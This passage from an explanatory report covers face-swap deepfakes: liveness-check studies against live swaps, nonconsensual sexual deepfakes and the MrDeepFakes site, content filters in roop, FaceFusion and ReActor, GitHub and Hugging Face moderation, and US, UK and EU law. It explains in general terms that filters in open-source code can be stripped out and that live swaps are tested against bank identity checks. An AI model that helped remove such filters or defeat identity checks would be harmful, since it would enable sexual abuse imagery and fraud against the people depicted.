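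Pirogov and Artemev suspect that the usual training and test data are too old. Two of the best-known collections consist largely of fakes from before 2019, with visible errors that newer models don't make. A detector that has learned to spot those errors has little evidence to use when a fake lacks them. The test was limited to single images, so the detectors could not pick up flicker, and to public research models rather than the commercial systems that banks buy. Sumsub sells such systems and benefits if the free ones look weak, but the data and code are public, so others can repeat the test.

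A second defence is a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, often by asking for a movement. A video made in advance cannot respond to a random request, but a live swap can, because the swapped face follows the fraudster's movements. Firc and colleagues therefore used the movements differently, expecting them to bring out visible faults in the swap that a detector could find.

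Six volunteers each recorded 18 live sessions, 6 as themselves and 12 with a swapped face, for a total of 108. Half of the 72 swapped sessions used DeepFaceLive with models trained on particular people, and the other half used FaceFusion with inswapper and four photos of each source face. Both tools sent their video through a virtual camera. Deep-Live-Cam was not tested, but it uses the same swapping model as the FaceFusion sessions. Every session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine movements in random order, each with a time limit.

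The detector had not been trained on output from either program. Its AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and averaged 0.988 over the requested movements. The size of this gain is uncertain because there were so few volunteers, but its 95% interval, 0.03 to 0.16, is entirely above zero. Only the swapped video passed through a virtual camera, so the detector may have responded partly to traces of that process. Both parts of a session were affected in this way, which makes the gain from the movements more trustworthy than either score alone.

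These scores are much better than those in Pirogov and Artemev's test, but the two are hard to compare. Firc and colleagues used a different detector and averaged its results over many frames of video from six volunteers, who were filmed in good daylight and came from the same broad ethnic group. It is still unclear how well the method would work with thousands of customers using cheap webcams in badly lit rooms.

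Firc and colleagues also tested a complete system, which combined several signals and required the user to finish every movement. It accepted 2 of 72 swapped sessions (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine ones (11.1%). At these rates, if 10,000 people applied for an account and 100 of them were impostors with swapped faces, the system would stop about 97 impostors and turn away about 1,100 honest applicants. A bank could send everyone it rejected to a human examiner, but that costs money. The false rejection rate is also unreliable because it is based on only four rejected sessions. Both rates leave out sessions in which someone ran out of time, because Firc and colleagues did not keep those.

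The median time to complete a movement was also longer with face swaps, at 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive, compared with 3.1 in genuine sessions. On its own, the average response time in a session had an AUC of 0.732, which is too weak to decide a case but possibly useful alongside other evidence. The extra time includes processing and virtual camera delays, so faster hardware could reduce it. A slow connection could also make an honest customer look suspicious.

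Some requested movements helped less than others. Firc and colleagues advise services to keep testing the movements they request against current face-swapping programs, since a movement that exposed an older program may reveal little about a newer one.

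## Nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, content filters and takedowns

A nonconsensual sexual deepfake is a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person, made without their consent. The Reddit user "deepfakes" was already making such videos in 2017. MrDeepFakes, a website that had a large video collection and a discussion forum, is the clearest documented link between this material and later open-source face swapping.

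### MrDeepFakes and the evidence on individual programs

iperov, the developer of DeepFaceLab and DeepFaceLive, sent users to the site. The DeepFaceLive page listed it among the project's communication groups as "the biggest NSFW English deepfake community" (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the usual label for nude or sexual content). DeepFaceLab's page linked to it too. When GitHub asked for the removal of those links in 2024, iperov objected that they led only to the forum, in the public discussion GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. The links show that the project relied on a sexual deepfake site for part of its user community. They don't show how many of the site's videos came from DeepFaceLab.

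MrDeepFakes closed in 2025. According to its closing notice, a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service and data loss made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the biggest deepfake porn site on the internet* could not identify the provider or determine why it withdrew. The forum and videos went offline, but anyone who had DeepFaceLab could still use it.

The evidence on roop and inswapper is less direct. ReActor, an extension derived from roop that also uses inswapper, was advertised as having no filter for sexual content. Its developer evidently expected some users to want that, but the advertisement doesn't show how many of them made sexual deepfakes of real people.

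Much of the research on sexual deepfakes concerns software other than face-swap tools. A face swap puts someone's face into an existing picture, so the body belongs to another person. A "nudify" program generates a nude body for a clothed person in a photo. Inswapper cannot do this, because it only produces a small square containing a face. Other models generate whole videos, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) observes that a few of these with downloadable weights have become the dominant tools for making realistic sexual deepfake videos. Face swapping can also be combined with image generation, as when extensions like ReActor put a real person's face on a generated body.

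Statistics on deepfakes often don't distinguish face swaps from other methods. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, cite a finding that 99% of deepfake videos on pornographic sites depicted women, without dividing the videos by technique. In their own experiment, they put image-editing tools rather than face-swap tools on Hugging Face as Spaces (hosted programs) and recorded what people asked for. The tools always returned an error instead of an image.

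In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. About 790 (73%) were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the supplied picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted in this way. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted minors. Recognisable people such as celebrities were involved in 3.6% of requests, though some of the other people pictured may have been AI-generated.

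Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise the tools for sexual use. I am less sure, because they removed duplicates but recorded no user identities. A few people who kept rewording a failed request could have raised the share considerably. The experiment is good evidence that people look for this function on ordinary image-editing pages, but it doesn't measure how often people use face-swapping programs for the same purpose.

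### What the notices ask and what the filters check

The developers of the face-swapping programs have responded to such misuse with notices, licence terms and content filters, which are checks in the program that refuse nude or other prohibited images.

| Program | What the developers ask of users | What the filter is meant to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Roop, early version | Get consent and do not hide that the result is a deepfake | "Inappropriate media" |
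| Roop, final version | Get consent, label deepfakes and obey local law | Inappropriate content such as nudity |
| Deep-Live-Cam | Get consent, label deepfakes and obey the law | Nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage |
| FaceFusion | No notice on the project page, but the licence restricts use | NSFW content |
| ReActor, before GitHub's block | Get consent, label deepfakes, obey local law and cause no harm | Nothing |
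| ReActor, after its return | The same | Nudity |

The notices for Roop and Deep-Live-Cam are very similar. Both mention artists who animate characters or model clothing, and both tell users to get consent from real people. Deep-Live-Cam's developers also say they may shut the project down or add watermarks if the law requires it.

FaceFusion relies on its licence, OpenRAIL-AS. A Responsible AI License (RAIL) forbids certain uses, and the letters A and S mean that the restrictions cover both the application and the source code. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a public generator for such licences with ten mandatory clauses. One forbids changing a real person's appearance or voice without prior informed consent, and another forbids false impersonations meant to deceive the public. FaceFusion's licence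 may not have come from this generator, so its wording could differ.

A licence has more legal force than a request, but it can't be enforced unless someone discovers the breach. FaceFusion runs on the user's own computer, so its developers don't see what people make with it. The person in the picture is not a party to the licence and usually can't enforce it. McDuff and colleagues argue that tools for tracking compliance are urgently needed.

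Content filters take effect earlier than takedowns. Typically, a classification network scores each image for how likely it is to be nude or sexual, and the program stops if the score is above a set limit. FaceFusion users see the program halt after it analyses a file. FaceFusion's FAQ says the program does not allow NSFW content "due to ethical considerations".

Technical details such as compression can affect how strict such a filter is. *FaceFusion Mobile model sets*, the documentation of an independent phone version, reports that compressing the filter's network raised its scores by about 0.087. If the limit were 0.5, a picture that scored 0.45 with the full network would score about 0.54 with the compressed one, and the app would refuse it. The app will not start if the filter's file is missing.

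The notices are mostly about consent, which none of these filters can check. A nudity filter treats an actor who has agreed to a nude scene the same as a victim who knows nothing about it. It also allows swaps into clothed but humiliating scenes, and it doesn't prevent fraud on video calls, where the scammer is normally clothed. Deep-Live-Cam's list is wider and includes war footage, which a nudity classifier cannot recognise.

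### Why a filter in open code cannot bind its users

With an online service, the filter runs on the company's computers and customers cannot change it. InsightFace prohibits using its commercial face-swapping service for nonconsensual sexual imagery or for attempts to defeat identity checks, and it can enforce those rules. Roop's filter is part of a program that people download with its source code. Roop's licence allows people to alter the code, and anyone who understands it can change the filter without the developers finding out.

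Only one person needs the skill to remove a filter, because they can pass the altered copy to thousands who could not have removed it themselves. The filter still stops people who use the official version and would not look for another. That may be a large group, given how many users struggled even to install these programs, but none of the studies discussed here measured its size.

Developers who include a filter mostly defend it as a way to limit harm. The developer of FaceFusion's phone version says that such software causes harm mainly through images of real people made without their consent, and that the filter and the licence exist to limit this. A filter also makes it harder to portray a project as a tool for sexual deepfakes, which matters to the sites that host it.

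ReActor's developer, who uses the name Gourieff, took the opposite view before the block, writing that mature people could judge for themselves what was good or bad and that filters would not help the others. A determined user can get around a filter, but one might still deter people who would act on an impulse if nothing stood in the way. Gourieff's argument also makes the user alone responsible for a harm that falls on someone else. ReActor's notice included a promise of "preventative measures" against unethical use, in wording close to roop's, while the top of the same page advertised that there was no filter.

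### GitHub's policy and the dispute over it

GitHub had already acted against sexual deepfake software in 2019, when it removed open-source versions of DeepNude, a nudify program, citing its ban on sexually obscene content, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019). The ban applies more clearly to images than to software, because code that generates obscene images may not contain any.

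In spring 2024 GitHub proposed a rule about the tools themselves and invited public comments for 30 days, until 20 May. The rule bars projects that are designed to make nonconsensual intimate images or disinformation, or that encourage such use. General-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion may stay. GitHub's staff compared this to their policy on malware, which permits security research but not code in use for active attacks. They distinguish the two by a project's context, including how its developers describe its intended use.

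Several commenters thought this was too vague. One pointed out that people commonly use Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes, so a rule that exempts it would not prevent many of them. Another asked what would happen if a developer presented a tool as something else, and suggested acting against the finished images instead. A third complained that GitHub had refused to remove game-cheating software, which the user thought had no good purpose either.

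The weakness raised in these objections is real. Roop and ReActor could do much the same thing to a picture, and the main differences were the filter and the description, which a developer can quickly change. Still, a rule based on descriptions does stop projects from openly recruiting users for abuse, and GitHub's staff claimed only that it would limit tools "configured for harm to a mass audience".

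The sharpest dispute was with iperov, who wrote that GitHub was going to remove DeepFaceLab in three days. iperov argued that removing such projects would drive researchers and developers underground and leave nothing for training deepfake detectors, and threatened to give a new face-replacement method only to paying customers. GitHub replied that it did not want to remove this kind of research. It offered more time and said DeepFaceLab could stay public "with a few modifications", mainly removing links to sites that promote and distribute nonconsensual intimate images.

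iperov had a point about detectors. Pirogov and Artemev's test, for example, depended on public copies of SimSwap and inswapper. But deleting a few links would not have deprived any researcher of code. iperov's other worry, that GitHub might demand more a year later, was harder to answer, since the policy leaves much to the judgement of its staff.

### ReActor's block and return

GitHub later blocked ReActor. The project's page after its return, reproduced in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, describes the new version as "based on blocked ReActor" but gives no date for the block. GitHub does not seem to have published its reasons, so the best clue is the developer's own understanding of the problem. Gourieff's change log for version 0.5.2 lists a new filter "to not violate GitHub rules" but doesn't identify the rule.

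The new version of ReActor for ComfyUI, an interface for image generators, appeared in 2025 with the label "SFW-Friendly" and a nudity detector. ReActor's extension for another interface also returned with a detector, according to SourcePulse's *sd-webui-reactor-sfw*. The face swapping still used inswapper, and version 0.5.2 added support for ReSwapper as an alternative.

The block changed the official version, which is the one most new users find. Gourieff had rejected filters on principle but added one to stay on GitHub. The block could not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Other copies on GitHub are hard to check because roop alone had thousands of forks, and a moderator would have to examine each one to know whether its filter was intact.

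Hugging Face has more effective control over Spaces, because they run on its own computers and stop working as soon as it disables them. It disabled a hosted copy of FaceFusion for violating its content policy, but did not publicly specify the rule or the date.

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but Bouchaud and Semenzin found few safeguards. They took up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked what users put in. The review covered only each Space's own code, so it could have missed safeguards built into the models. But in a second test, seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed an AI-generated person when asked.

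### The law on images, platforms and tools

The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without consent. The image must look authentic to a reasonable person, so a crude swap may not qualify. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act does not punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private, though state laws may.

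In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence under the Sexual Offences Act 2003 since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such an image of an adult or asking someone else to create it, and these came into force in February 2026. Making a sexual face swap of an adult without consent can therefore be a crime even if the maker never shares it.

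EU Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. This minimum does not cover deepfakes that are made but never publicly shared. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law, so the rules still vary between countries.

Platforms have separate duties. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required services that host users' content to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal intimate images and to take them down swiftly once aware of them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows of such content and fails to act can lose its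 protection from liability. These duties help victims whose images are online but are of little use against a repository that contains only code.

Rules on the tools themselves are newer, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act contains none. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, which still required legislation at the time. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved an addition to the AI Act that prohibits AI systems designed to make nonconsensual intimate content, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin reported in July that the ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, but that the Council of the EU still had to adopt it.

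The part about safeguards matters most for face swapping. Roop and FaceFusion are not designed for sexual images, but a version without a filter might count as lacking reasonable safeguards. An open licence would be no defence, because the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover prohibited practices. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether a filter that users can delete is a reasonable safeguard, and they may struggle to enforce their decision against an anonymous developer outside the EU.
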